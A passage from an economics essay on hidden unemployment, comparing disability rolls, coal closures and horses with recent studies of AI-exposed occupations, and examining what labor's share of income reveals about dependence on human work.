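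Judged by official unemployment alone, these places had recovered. Beatty and Fothergill point out in their work on older industrial towns that by the end of the 2010s the British rate was lower than at any time since the mid-1970s, when the big industrial job losses were only beginning. In *The persistence of hidden unemployment among incapacity claimants in large parts of Britain* (2023), they concluded that hidden unemployment persisted, though it was somewhat lower than in the early 2000s. Sickness remains a very common reason for being outside the labor force. Fix Radio's *Unemployment climbs to 5.2% as older workers leave the workforce* gives the official figure for late 2025 as 2.79 million working-age people. That figure comes from statistics on why people aren't working, and it doesn't show how many of them would have jobs if more employers were hiring.

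### Disability benefits and the American unemployment rate

The United States had a milder version of the same problem. Between 1984 and 2001, the share of adults below retirement age who received Social Security Disability Insurance rose by 60%, bringing the total to 5.3 million people, even though general health was improving. *The Rise in the Disability Rolls and the Decline in Unemployment* (Autor and Duggan, 2003) attributes the increase to easier qualification rules, lower demand for less skilled workers, and benefits that had risen relative to what these workers could earn.

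They estimate that these changes together made high school dropouts twice as likely to leave the labor force after losing a job. Some people who would once have looked for work applied for disability benefits instead, which lowered the measured unemployment rate by half a percentage point.

Half a point is a lot for an unemployment rate that usually moves by a tenth or two a month, but it involves only about one in seven people on disability benefits. The US labor force had about 144 million members in 2001, so roughly 750,000 unemployed people would have to leave it to lower the rate that much. Most of the other beneficiaries presumably wouldn't have been looking for work anyway.

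The size of the effect depends on what beneficiaries would have done without the program, which nobody can observe. Autor and Duggan (2001) put it at two-thirds of a point in an earlier version of the paper, *The Rise in Disability Recipiency and the Decline in Unemployment*. The causes of the rise in beneficiaries are also debatable. More women had worked long enough to qualify by 2001 than in 1984, and the large postwar generation was reaching the age at which disabilities become common. Both changes would have increased the number of beneficiaries even if demand for low-skilled workers had not fallen. This is a serious problem for treating the whole rise as hidden unemployment, but less so for Autor and Duggan's estimate, which rests on how displaced dropouts behaved.

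Disability rolls can show that people are leaving the labor force, but the China shock suggests that they miss most of those who leave. In exposed areas, about seven-tenths of the fall in employment showed up outside the labor force, but only about a tenth of the people who lost work went on to disability insurance. Most of those who left must have relied on something else, such as a partner's income, savings or a pension. Policy also affects the rolls. If a government tightens the medical test, they may shrink without anyone finding a job.

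### What happened to the horses

Horses are the extreme case because their population shrank as their work lost value. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who reports that England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901, the most ever, and fewer than two million by 1924. Clark points out that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but by the end that wage wouldn't have paid for the horse's feed.

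Suppose that 95% of England's horses were working in 1901, which would put the whole herd at 3.42 million. Owners then sold unneeded horses for slaughter and bred fewer new ones. If 95% of the remaining horses were working in 1924, the "employment rate" of horses would be unchanged. Dividing the two million horses working in 1924 by the 1901 herd instead gives 58%.

Railways had taken over long-distance haulage and steam engines were driving machinery well before 1901, but the number of working horses kept growing because there was still plenty of work for them on farms, in mines and on short trips through town. An observer in 1900 could have pointed to a century in which machines replaced horses in one job after another while the total number of working horses rose to a record. The number fell quickly once the internal combustion engine could do most of the remaining work.

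The comparison between horses and people fails in several ways. Owners decided how many horses to breed and keep, and a horse had no savings, vote or legal rights. People who lose their jobs can learn a different trade, live on benefits or campaign for a change in policy, and they buy much of what the economy produces. Horses could do only a narrow range of physical work, so machines that took over hauling and plowing left them very little to do. A human population doesn't shrink by 40% in a generation because employers need fewer workers. A drop in births would take 16 years to reach the population that the US household survey covers.

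But a shrinking denominator can also mislead when we count people, especially in small areas. When jobless miners move away, their old district's employment rate rises even though nobody there has found work, as in the town of 100 adults. Unlike the horses, the miners are still alive and may be working elsewhere. Because a local employment rate also rises in a recovery, it needs to appear next to the number of people with jobs and the number who have left.

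The table shows which statistics responded in each case and which didn't. The delays are approximate because the evidence on American trade compares years that are far apart and the coalfield accounts depend on a census held once a decade.

| Shock | What caught it | What missed or understated it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese imports, US | Local employment-population ratio, participation, household earnings and disability payments | Unemployment rate (rose by about a third as much as it would have if everyone had searched), manufacturing pay, trade assistance payments | Visible within the 7 to 10 years between measurements; still visible in 2019 |
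| Coal mine closures, Britain | Census accounts of men's work and migration, incapacity claims | Registered unemployment | Accounts for 1981–91 appeared in 1996; incapacity claims rose over about two decades |
| Growth of disability benefits, US | Number of beneficiaries, exits by displaced high school dropouts | Unemployment rate (about half a point too low) | The rolls grew from 1984; the first estimate of the effect cited here came in 2001 |
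| Engines replacing horses, England | Number of working horses | Share of surviving horses at work (hypothetical) | Numbers rose until 1901, decades after rail and steam had taken over some of the work |

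## Is AI keeping people out of work without making them unemployed?

Researchers studying AI have to establish both whether jobs disappeared and where the workers went, whereas we already know that jobs disappeared because of Chinese imports and British pit closures. By late 2026, several researchers had found that employers were hiring fewer young people into the occupations most exposed to AI. It is much less clear whether those young people are out of the labor force. Many seem to have taken other jobs, and among Americans aged 18 to 24, most of the fall in employment between 2023 and 2025 showed up as unemployment. Among recent college graduates, however, up to half of the fall in employment came from lower labor force participation, which the unemployment rate doesn't capture.

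### The last-occupation problem

Most of this research sorts occupations by AI exposure, a score for how much of their work AI can do or already does. Researchers can then test whether unemployment has risen more in highly exposed occupations than in others. In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, a January 2026 analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Atkinson and Yamco explain why this test can fail.

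The CPS records what an unemployed person did in their last job, not what job they want. A computer science graduate who waited tables as a student and can't find work as a programmer counts as an unemployed waiter. A graduate who has never had a job has no last occupation, so comparisons between occupations leave her out.

Classifying unemployed people by their last job can hide the harm AI does. Suppose that 1,000 people work in exposed occupations, with another 40 unemployed, and 1,000 work in unexposed occupations, with another 60 unemployed. Software firms then stop hiring beginners, and 20 graduates who used to wait tables look for programming jobs without success. Unemployment in the exposed occupations stays at 40 ÷ 1,040, or 3.8%. The graduates are counted as unemployed waiters, so the rate in the unexposed occupations rises from 5.7% to 80 ÷ 1,080, or 7.4%. Someone comparing the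 two rates would conclude that AI had done no harm.

Atkinson and Yamco therefore looked at employment. They ranked occupations by exposure, split them into thirds and averaged CPS data over 12 months to reduce noise. For people aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed third, which includes secretaries and customer service representatives, the "share of employment" fell from 16.4% in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to 15.5% in September 2025. Employment in the other groups held roughly steady or rose.

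They don't say what the 16.4% is a share of. It can't be all American employment, because people aged 20 to 24 make up only about 9% of the labor force. It is presumably a share either of employed people aged 20 to 24 or of everyone that age. If it covers only those with jobs, it could fall because young workers moved into other occupations, even if none of them lost work. If it covers everyone that age, some of the people missing from exposed occupations may have no job, but others may have a different one. Neither version measures how many young people stopped working. Atkinson and Yamco also calculate that if everyone behind the decline had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage point, or about 170,000 people.

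The data on monthly moves are more informative. Young workers in exposed occupations did not become unemployed more often than before, and young job seekers' chances of finding work changed in the same way as everyone else's. The main change was that fewer people entered these jobs from outside the labor force. Among young people who had just entered the labor force, the chance of getting a job in the most exposed occupations within the first month fell by more than 3 percentage points from its peak in November 2023.

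That is good evidence that these occupations became harder to enter. But the calculation includes only people who entered the labor force, counting those who found no job as unemployed, so it leaves out graduates who never started looking for work.

### A 19% shortfall in payroll records

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They found no sign that AI was destroying jobs across the economy. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

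Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure compares the two groups:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

Nearly half of that 19% shortfall comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The total number of workers aged 22 to 25 at these firms fell by only about 2%. The exposed occupations had employed 57% of the age group, and their decline reduced its total employment by about 6 percentage points, but growth in other occupations added back about 4. Overall employment at the same firms rose by 6%, so young people clearly fell behind, but the 19% is a much better measure of which occupations they work in than of whether they have a job.

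Reduced hiring explains the gap. Since 2022, employers have hired and lost staff at lower rates, and young workers' departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Official statistics usually count a laid-off worker as unemployed and record their occupation, but no statistic records who an employer would otherwise have hired.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and give several reasons for caution. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and adjusting for this reduces the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 to 9 percentage points. In another version of the sample, the adjusted gap is 6 points and no longer statistically significant. The smaller estimate is better if something other than AI hurt graduates' jobs, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may be replacing the kind of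 knowledge that people learn at college. If so, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that decline reversed the pandemic boom, returning relative employment to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. A simple return to normal should have ended there, but the decline continued for more than three years, which suggests a new cause, though not necessarily AI.

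The comparison with national data worries me more. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, a large yearly Census Bureau survey, it was only 2.2 points, and the margin of error included zero. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services, but different ones for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the most exposed occupations. Changes in the survey's population weights may explain part of the difference, since the survey's gap rises to 4.7 points without them. Young workers may also have moved to firms outside the ADP sample, which includes few small companies and, in its main version, no new ones.

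Payroll records count jobs, so they can't show what happened to people who weren't hired. If a firm doesn't hire someone in 2026 whom it would have hired in 2021, its payroll has no record of that person, who could be working for a ten-person company, studying for a master's degree or applying for jobs.

### Government records and new graduates

Federal records reduce the worry that ADP's customers are unrepresentative. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used Census Bureau data that match workers to employers and found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the industries and states most exposed to AI in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Their employment stayed stable in less exposed industries. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to interest rate policy and finds some evidence that the trends had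 begun to shift around the start of the pandemic.

Hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, which is early for AI to be the cause, since few firms could have reorganized their work around it by then. In *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal call such early effects "somewhat surprising" because the models of 2022 could do so little. They find AI a more plausible cause of the declines from 2024 onward.

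*Graduating into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, tracks people instead of jobs. It scores each college major's exposure to AI by the occupations its graduates entered before generative AI, then measures graduates' employment and earnings at fixed times after they leave college. In the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

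Tracking the employment rate of a group of graduates is a much better way to detect people failing to enter work than counting payroll jobs. The group is fixed, so a graduate whom nobody hires lowers the rate even if she never looks for work. The rate alone doesn't show whether she is looking for work, has gone on to further study or has given up.

Some evidence points against a large change. Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads Are Responding to the Rise of AI* found that the share of young graduates going into the three most common occupations for their degree had changed little over time, even in computer science. If employers had shut graduates out of their usual fields, that share should have fallen, unless it includes only graduates who have jobs.

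### Are 1.5 million white-collar jobs missing?

The largest estimate in this debate comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report that the Burning Glass Institute released in November 2026 together with RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, helped to found. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have if growth had stayed on its path from 2005 to 2019. The report's researchers wrote of the missing workers, "They're not being hired in the first place."

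Less than half of the shortfall is a measured decline. White-collar employment has fallen by about 0.7 million since April 2023, which puts it at about 32.6 million then. The other 0.8 million are jobs that the old trend predicts and that employers never created. Different benchmarks give quite different answers:

| What white-collar employment should have done | Expected jobs (millions) | Shortfall (millions) |
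|---|---|---|
| Stayed at its April 2023 level | 32.6 | 0.7 |
| Followed the 2005–2019 trend, but with growth 0.3 percentage point a year slower after 2019 | 32.7 | 0.8 |
| Followed the 2005–2019 trend | 33.4 | 1.5 |
| Grown as fast as the rest of the economy since April 2023 | 33.7 | 1.8 |

(The last row is approximate because it takes total employment from the household survey.)

The trend extends almost seven years past the data it is based on, so small differences in the growth rate add up. The shortfall disappears if growth since 2019 should have been about 0.7 percentage point a year slower than the trend. Some slowdown was likely, because immigration has dropped and the large postwar generation has been retiring. Even the 0.7 million may overstate the problem, because April 2023 came just after the pandemic hiring boom. The report's researchers mention that boom and higher interest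 rates as other possible causes.

Their more direct evidence comes from job postings. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while across the broader economy it hardly changed.

The count of missing jobs can also include people who are working elsewhere. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs after April 2023, so someone who would once have become an insurance clerk may now work in a hospital. She would count toward the 1.5 million even though she has never been out of work.

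### Studies that find little

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found no significant loss of total employment in the occupations where AI had advanced the most, but an effect appears when workers are separated by age.

Researchers split the tasks of nearly 900 occupations into about 99,000 smaller pieces. They had language models from three companies rate how much of each piece AI could do at four stages of its development, from the software that preceded chatbots to AI agents. They then used the Current Population Survey (CPS) to compare the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026. The number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for every extra 12 points of AI exposure on a 100-point scale, roughly the gap between an average office job and an average computer job. The same comparison for the years before generative AI showed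 a decline of less than 1%, which was not statistically significant.

Total employment fell by an estimated 1.9% for the same increase in exposure, but the survey is too small to distinguish this from zero. Workers under 30 hold about a quarter of these jobs, so an 8% loss among them would by itself reduce total employment by about 2%, close to the estimated fall.

Unemployment didn't rise among young people who had last worked in these occupations, which is consistent with employers having stopped hiring and the CPS having counted the rejected applicants elsewhere. Dominski and colleagues also linked interviews with the same people in consecutive months. For each 12 points of exposure, about 0.5 fewer people per 100 young workers entered these occupations each month from unemployment or from outside the labor force. Departures didn't increase. The estimate for entries is only weakly significant,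 though it is stronger for young people without a college degree. Because it combines job seekers with people outside the labor force, it doesn't show how many had been neither working nor looking for work.

The losses fell mostly on young people without a degree and on office and customer service work. Customer service representatives account for about a quarter of the estimated losses, and computer occupations for 2%. Most of the publicity has gone to graduates. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reported that some of them, especially in computer science, faced a job market as hard as in a major recession. The estimate for young graduates is a decline of about 3%, but its margin of error includes both a loss of nearly 10% and a modest gain, so both findings may be right.

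I would be cautious about the size of the 8% estimate. It was about 3% for the three years ending in the last quarter of 2025 and jumped to 8% one quarter later. AI agents were spreading at the time, but we can't separate their effect from anything else that happened in early 2026 with only two quarters of data. The method also compares worker counts across years, so the population updates of January 2025 and January 2026 could have distorted the estimate if they changed the measured workforce more in some occupations than in others.

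According to the Stanford brief, unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage point in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 point in the least exposed fifth. SIEPR interprets these similar increases as a general softening of the job market. But the comparison groups unemployed people by their last job, so the results would look much the same even if employers had turned away thousands of beginners.

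It also updates a comparison in *AI and Jobs*, an Economic Innovation Group study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag. That study used the same exposure scores and found that unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed workers and 0.94 among the least exposed between 2022 and early 2025. If the figures are comparable, unemployment has since risen by almost another half point among the most exposed and edged down among the least exposed. The unemployed people in the most exposed group once held exposed jobs, so the official rate includes them in the normal way. Dominski and colleagues likewise found that unemployment among college graduates rose by about half a percentage point for each 12 points of exposure.

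*Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) examines which moves accounted for such increases. It combines exposure with how often employers in each industry ask for AI skills. Unemployment rose more among workers who scored high on both than among other groups. These workers didn't lose jobs more often, but they took longer to find new ones once unemployed. Ahn and Carollo estimate that this has raised the unemployment rate consistent with a normal economy by about 0.2 percentage point, though the estimate is considerably uncertain. Longer searches could eventually lead more people to give up looking, but Ahn and Carollo also saw recent signs of recovery in hiring.

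### Testing for exit directly

Eckhardt and Goldschlag asked whether workers displaced by AI leave the labor force instead of becoming unemployed. They calculated the chance that an employed person would be outside the labor force a year later. This chance was lowest for the fifth of workers most exposed to AI, and had stayed roughly flat since 2022. They also found no increase in moves from highly exposed to less exposed occupations. Results were broadly similar with four other measures of exposure.

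This is the most direct test of exit in the AI literature, and it counts against the idea that large numbers of office workers had left the labor force by early 2025. It could still have missed a modest increase. A fifth of American workers is about 33 million people, so a rise of half a percentage point in the yearly chance of leaving would mean about 160,000 extra exits and would barely show on a chart. The test also loses anyone who moves in with relatives after losing a job, because the CPS doesn't follow people who move. It also misses people who were never hired, because it starts with people who have jobs.

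Participation among all young people avoids that last problem. In the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), Rodgers and Kassens measured changes between April 2023 and December 2025, in percentage points:

| | Employment-population ratio | Unemployment rate | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone aged 18–24 | −2.24 | +3.51 | −0.35 |
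| Recent college graduates | −3.23 | +1.98 | −1.58 |
| New entrants with at most a high school diploma | +0.81 | +0.19 | +0.99 |

Nationally, the share of 18- to 24-year-olds with jobs fell by 2.24 percentage points. Lower labor force participation explains at most 0.35 points of that fall, or about a sixth, and higher unemployment explains the rest. But in the seven central states that the St. Louis Fed wholly or partly covers, participation rose enough to outweigh higher unemployment, so a larger share of young people had jobs.

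Among graduates, by contrast, participation fell by 1.58 points, enough to explain up to half of their fall in employment. Some may have gone on to further study and others may have stopped looking for work, but the unemployment rate doesn't count either group. Among people with at most a high school diploma, employment rose slightly. Dominski and colleagues found the biggest losses in exposed occupations among young people without a degree. Together, the results suggest that many of these young people found other work, though the groups and dates don't match exactly. The average also hides large differences. Among Black new entrants with at most a high school diploma, employment fell by 6.27 points, mostly through a very large rise in unemployment.

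Rodgers and Kassens attribute about 45% of the fall in the employment-population ratio for ages 18 to 24 to growing demand for AI skills, and assign a larger role to the general decline in job openings. They base the 45% estimate on the number of job advertisements that ask for AI skills, a requirement that may make it harder for beginners to qualify. The estimate doesn't measure how many tasks employers have automated.

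The model also doesn't explain why graduates' participation fell. Its five factors together predict a rise of 0.93 point, including 0.70 from demand for AI skills. The decline is real enough to investigate, but nothing in this analysis connects it to AI.

### Comparing the designs

In the table, "exit" means leaving the labor force after having a job, and "missing entry" means never getting one in the first place.

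| Study | Whom it covers | Could it show exit? | Could it show missing entry? | Can it attribute either to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson and Yamco | People aged 20–55 in the CPS, by occupation | Partly, through monthly moves | Yes for exposed occupations, but not for people who never look | No, only a correlation with exposure |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Full-time jobs at ADP client firms | No, it shows departures but not where people go | Only as fewer hires | No |
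| Tucker | Jobs in federal records, by industry and state | No | Only as fewer hires | Partly, from the timing, which may be too early |
| Orr and colleagues | College graduates, by major | No, unless it separates job seekers from others | Yes, as graduates without jobs | Partly, by comparing majors |
| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | All white-collar jobs | No | Only as a gap from a trend | No |
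| Dominski and colleagues | Workers and recent workers in the CPS, by occupation | Partly, through linked interviews | Yes for exposed occupations | Partly, with checks against earlier years |
| SIEPR | Unemployed people, by last occupation | No | No | No |
| Ahn and Carollo | Workers and job seekers in the CPS, by exposure and demand for AI skills | No, its main results compare employment with unemployment | No | Partly, after adjusting for earlier trends |
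| Eckhardt and Goldschlag | People with jobs, followed for a year | Yes | No | No |
| St. Louis Fed | Everyone aged 18–24, and older adults | Yes, but mixed with missing entry | Yes, but mixed with exit | Weakly, through job advertisements |

Only the St. Louis Fed figures cover everyone in an age group, including people who have never worked, but they provide little evidence about AI. The studies with the best information on AI exposure need an occupation for each person, so they can't include anyone who never got a first job. Scoring people by their college major solves this problem for graduates, but not for young people without degrees who might have become customer service agents.

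It is hard to isolate AI's effect even among the people these studies cover. A Brookings review points out that occupations exposed to AI also differ in how much employers over-hired during the pandemic and how easily people can do the work from home. Remote work is the strongest rival explanation, because it makes beginners harder to train. When Dominski and colleagues adjusted for the amount of remote work in each occupation, the 8% decline they had found shrank to between 4% and 6%, and in some versions it was no longer clearly significant. They also cite a study based on online profiles and job postings, in which the effect of AI exposure fell to about zero, and research from the Nordic countries that found little effect on young workers.

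The Brookings review adds that economists have barely studied how AI affects people's willingness to work. AI could make free time more enjoyable or household chores quicker, and it could make applying for jobs more frustrating if software screens every application. Some people would then leave the workforce for reasons that have little to do with whether employers still needed them.

Comparing places or firms by how much they use AI doesn't settle whether AI is keeping people out of work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states that use Anthropic's Claude the most for their size, and by much less in the states that use it least. But the Stanford brief cites a study in which firms that bought AI tools increased their employment by 10% over the next two years. That may be because growing firms are more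 likely to buy AI. Firms that buy AI may also win customers from competitors, which then hire fewer people, and a study of the firms that bought AI would not count those lost jobs.

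## Does labor's share of income show how much human work matters?

The labor share is the percentage of an economy's income that goes to workers as wages, salaries and benefits. It is calculated from data on income and output, without classifying anyone as employed or unemployed, so it avoids the gaps in payroll records, which leave out people whom nobody hires, and in the unemployment rate, which leaves out people who stop looking for work. In the US nonfarm business sector, the labor share was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

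Suppose an insurance company replaces five clerks with software and sells as many policies as before. Most of the clerks' wages become profit for the company or the software supplier, and the labor share falls. The share ends up equally low whether the clerks look for new jobs, retire early, or were never hired because the company bought the software instead.

In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, Chen (2026) lists three ways AI could lower labor's share of income: layoffs, lower pay for people who keep their jobs, and hiring that never happens. Layoffs show up in claims for unemployment benefits, and lower pay shows up in wage data. Chen expects missing hires to come first and to be the hardest to detect, because they appear only in job postings, and with a delay. The labor share should respond to all three, but a change in it wouldn't show which one was responsible.

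### A 1% fall in work

The labor share is also closely related to economic relevance, which depends on how much output would disappear if people stopped working. A competitive firm keeps hiring as long as another hour of work brings in more than it costs, so the wage ends up equal to what the last hour adds. If everyone worked 1% less, the economy would lose output worth about 1% of its total wage bill. As a percentage of output,

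fall in output ≈ labor share × fall in work

If labor's share of income is 60%, 1% less work means 0.6% less output. Hulten's theorem applies the same logic to industries. In an efficient economy, if an industry's sales equal 5% of GDP, a 1% productivity gain in that industry raises GDP by 0.05%.

The rule assumes that machines and technology stay as they are and that the cut is spread evenly over all kinds of work. If the missing 1% included every air traffic controller, the loss would be much larger. It also assumes that firms compete for both customers and staff. When they don't, the effect of a small change becomes

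fall in output ≈ labor share × markup ÷ pay ratio × fall in work

The markup is a firm's price divided by the cost of making one more unit. The pay ratio is the wage divided by the revenue that another worker would bring in, and it falls below 1 when employers have the power to underpay. If prices are 10% above cost and workers get 90% of what they bring in, a labor share of 53% implies that losing 1% of work would reduce output by about 0.65% (0.53 × 1.10 ÷ 0.90).

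Market power therefore makes the labor share understate how much the economy depends on workers, and a change in market power can create a misleading trend. If markups rise from zero to 10% and firms keep producing in the same way, a labor share of 60% drops to 54.5%. Owners get more of the income, but the economy depends on workers as much as before.

### Removing most of the work

Even in a perfectly competitive economy, the rule holds only for small changes. How much output survives a large loss of labor depends on how easily machines can replace people. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms increase machines relative to workers when workers become 1% more expensive relative to machines. A standard production function with this property is

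output = (0.4 × K^r + 0.6 × L^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

As before, K is capital and L is labor. When σ is 1, the formula turns into the K^0.4 × L^0.6 used earlier to illustrate Restrepo's argument. If K and L both start at 1, output is 1 and the labor share is 60%, whatever the elasticity. Keeping K at 1 and removing labor gives the following losses of output:

| Work removed | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
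|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 34% | 32% |
| 95% | 92% | 83% | 71% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% |

The three economies respond almost identically to small losses of work. But if 95% of the work disappears, output falls to 8% of its original level in the economy with σ of 0.5, and to 29% in the one with σ of 2. With no human work at all, the economy with σ of 2 would still produce 16% of its original output. If AI raised the elasticity from 0.5 to 2 and nothing else changed, the economy would become much less dependent on people, but the labor share would still be 60%.

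We don't know the elasticity well enough to fill this gap. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) cites studies that put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor between 0.5 and 1.5, and estimates 0.92 for the United States. Those estimates come from ordinary changes in wages and investment, so we can't use them to predict what would happen if nearly everyone stopped working. The elasticity is also higher when firms have more time to adjust, since a company that loses half its staff can do little in a month but could redesign its whole business in ten years.

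The labor share can also rise when people leave work. In the economy with σ of 0.5, the last 5% of the work earns 97% of all income because the remaining work is so scarce. With σ of 2, it earns 25%. So if many workers retire by choice and machines are poor substitutes for them, the labor share should rise, whereas displacement by machines should lower it. This difference would help distinguish retirement from displacement if σ were well below 1, but with a value as close to 1 as Autor and Kausik's, retirement would hardly change the labor share.

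### When the share goes to zero

In Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI, by contrast, the labor share approaches the fraction of output that would disappear if everyone stopped working. That fraction is H ÷ (Q + H), where, as before, Q is the stock of computing power and H is the amount needed to replicate human work. A labor share of 60% in that economy means output would fall by 60% without human work, whereas today output could collapse entirely at the same share.

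The labor share goes to zero in this model because output can grow without limit while wages can't rise above a ceiling. Computers end up doing at least part of every kind of work that growth depends on, such as energy production and logistics, because otherwise the fixed number of people would hold back growth. People may keep some inessential jobs to themselves, but firms would automate those too if wages rose above the cost of the computing power that could replace the workers.

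This could take a long time even after AGI arrives. Restrepo cites an estimate of about 10^21 operations a second for all current computers, while all human brains together would manage roughly 10^26 to 10^28. If that were the computing power needed to replace human work, the world's capacity would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8-million-fold before the labor share fell to one half. At one doubling a year, that takes 16 to 23 years. (AI may need far less computing power than a brain for many jobs, in which case the share would fall sooner.)

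How wages change along the way depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, total wages rise steadily, although people with a particular skill can lose ground for a while. If the limit is the discovery of new algorithms, wages are volatile. People whose skill AI can't yet reproduce may earn a large premium, which vanishes once AI can do all their tasks. High and rising pay in an occupation is therefore poor evidence that its workers are safe from automation. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, praise the model's clarity and describe its subject as "a possible — and radical — future".

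Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give more attention to outcomes in which the labor share holds up. They split all work into tiny tasks ranked by complexity. Computers can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. Automating a task raises output, because machines are plentiful, but it also crowds workers into the tasks that remain. Whether wages rise depends on how quickly investment adds machines compared with how quickly tasks are automated. If investment is fast enough, people stay scarce relative to machines and the remaining human tasks become more valuable. If it is too slow, a worker eventually earns no more than a unit of capital.

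With the paper's illustrative parameters, and an endless supply of more complex tasks, the race has these long-run results:

| Yearly decline in the share of tasks that only people can do | Wages | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 9% | Grow as fast as output | Settles at a constant level |
| 9% to 18% | Grow, but more slowly than output | Goes to zero |
| More than 18% | Fall to what a unit of capital earns | Goes to zero |

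Korinek and Suh write that the labor share approaches 100% for declines between 9% and 18%, but this appears to be a slip. By their own formulas, a 12% yearly decline makes wages grow by 12% a year and output by 18%, so the labor share must shrink toward zero even though pay doubles about every six years.

Korinek and Suh also simulate cases in which human tasks have a maximum complexity. If computers reach that maximum in 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete. If they reach it in five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, automation advances quickly, then slows on a long tail of hard tasks. Wages collapse but start to recover around year nine, when enough machines have accumulated to make people scarce again.

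Extensions of the model can make the outlook for workers worse or better. If production needs a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, human labor eventually stops being scarce, even with an endless supply of complex tasks. If AI speeds up research, wages can grow again after a collapse. Societies might also reserve some jobs for people, such as judge and priest.

These assumptions matter for the worry about gradual disempowerment. In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham notes that the only chart in the paper by Kulveit and colleagues is inspired by the 20-year scenario, which assumes a limit to how complex human tasks can be. Without a limit, the labor share can hold up. But Nottingham also relays the economist Phil Trammell's objection that high wages are an incentive to automate, so a large labor share may attract investment in automation that ends it.

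Labor's share could also fall late and fast. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there is ten times as much capital as labor, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is only 0.2. Their formula gives a labor share of 91% when machines can do 80% of tasks, and 9% when they can do 91%. The share would therefore change little while the first 80% of tasks became automatable.

### When the share holds up

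People may always want some things because a person makes them. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows that even a mild preference of this kind could keep the labor share high. In its example, well-being depends on machine-made goods (K) and human work (L):

well-being = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In this example, machines can provide up to 10 units of well-being and people at most 1. The number of people is limited, while machine-made goods become so plentiful that one more is worth almost nothing. Prices follow the value of the last unit, so nearly all spending goes to human work. With K at 10 and L at 1, the labor share is about 99%, but removing all human work would reduce well-being by only 6%, from 10.6 to 10.0.

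Labor's share of income can be 60% in an economy that depends almost entirely on human work, and 99% in one that depends on it very little. This is because the share reflects the value of the last hour of work and leaves out the value of all the other hours.

Forethought doubts that labor's share of income will stay high in practice. Land, patented goods and historical artifacts are also scarce, and countries could spend almost unlimited amounts on outdoing each other's armies. Human services also take up the customer's time. Going to a concert would mean missing far superior machine-made entertainment, and at some point people might not go even if the tickets were free. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation, the sector that comes closest to selling the human touch, are less than 0.6% of US GDP.

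### A smaller share can come with higher pay

The average hourly wage equals the labor share times output per hour. If the share falls from 60% to 54% while output per hour rises by 20%, the wage rises by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08).

Autor and Kausik argue that this is the usual case. They show that in a competitive economy, the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. They estimate that the share is above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries, so automation that lowers it should raise average pay. By their calculation, the falling share contributed about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

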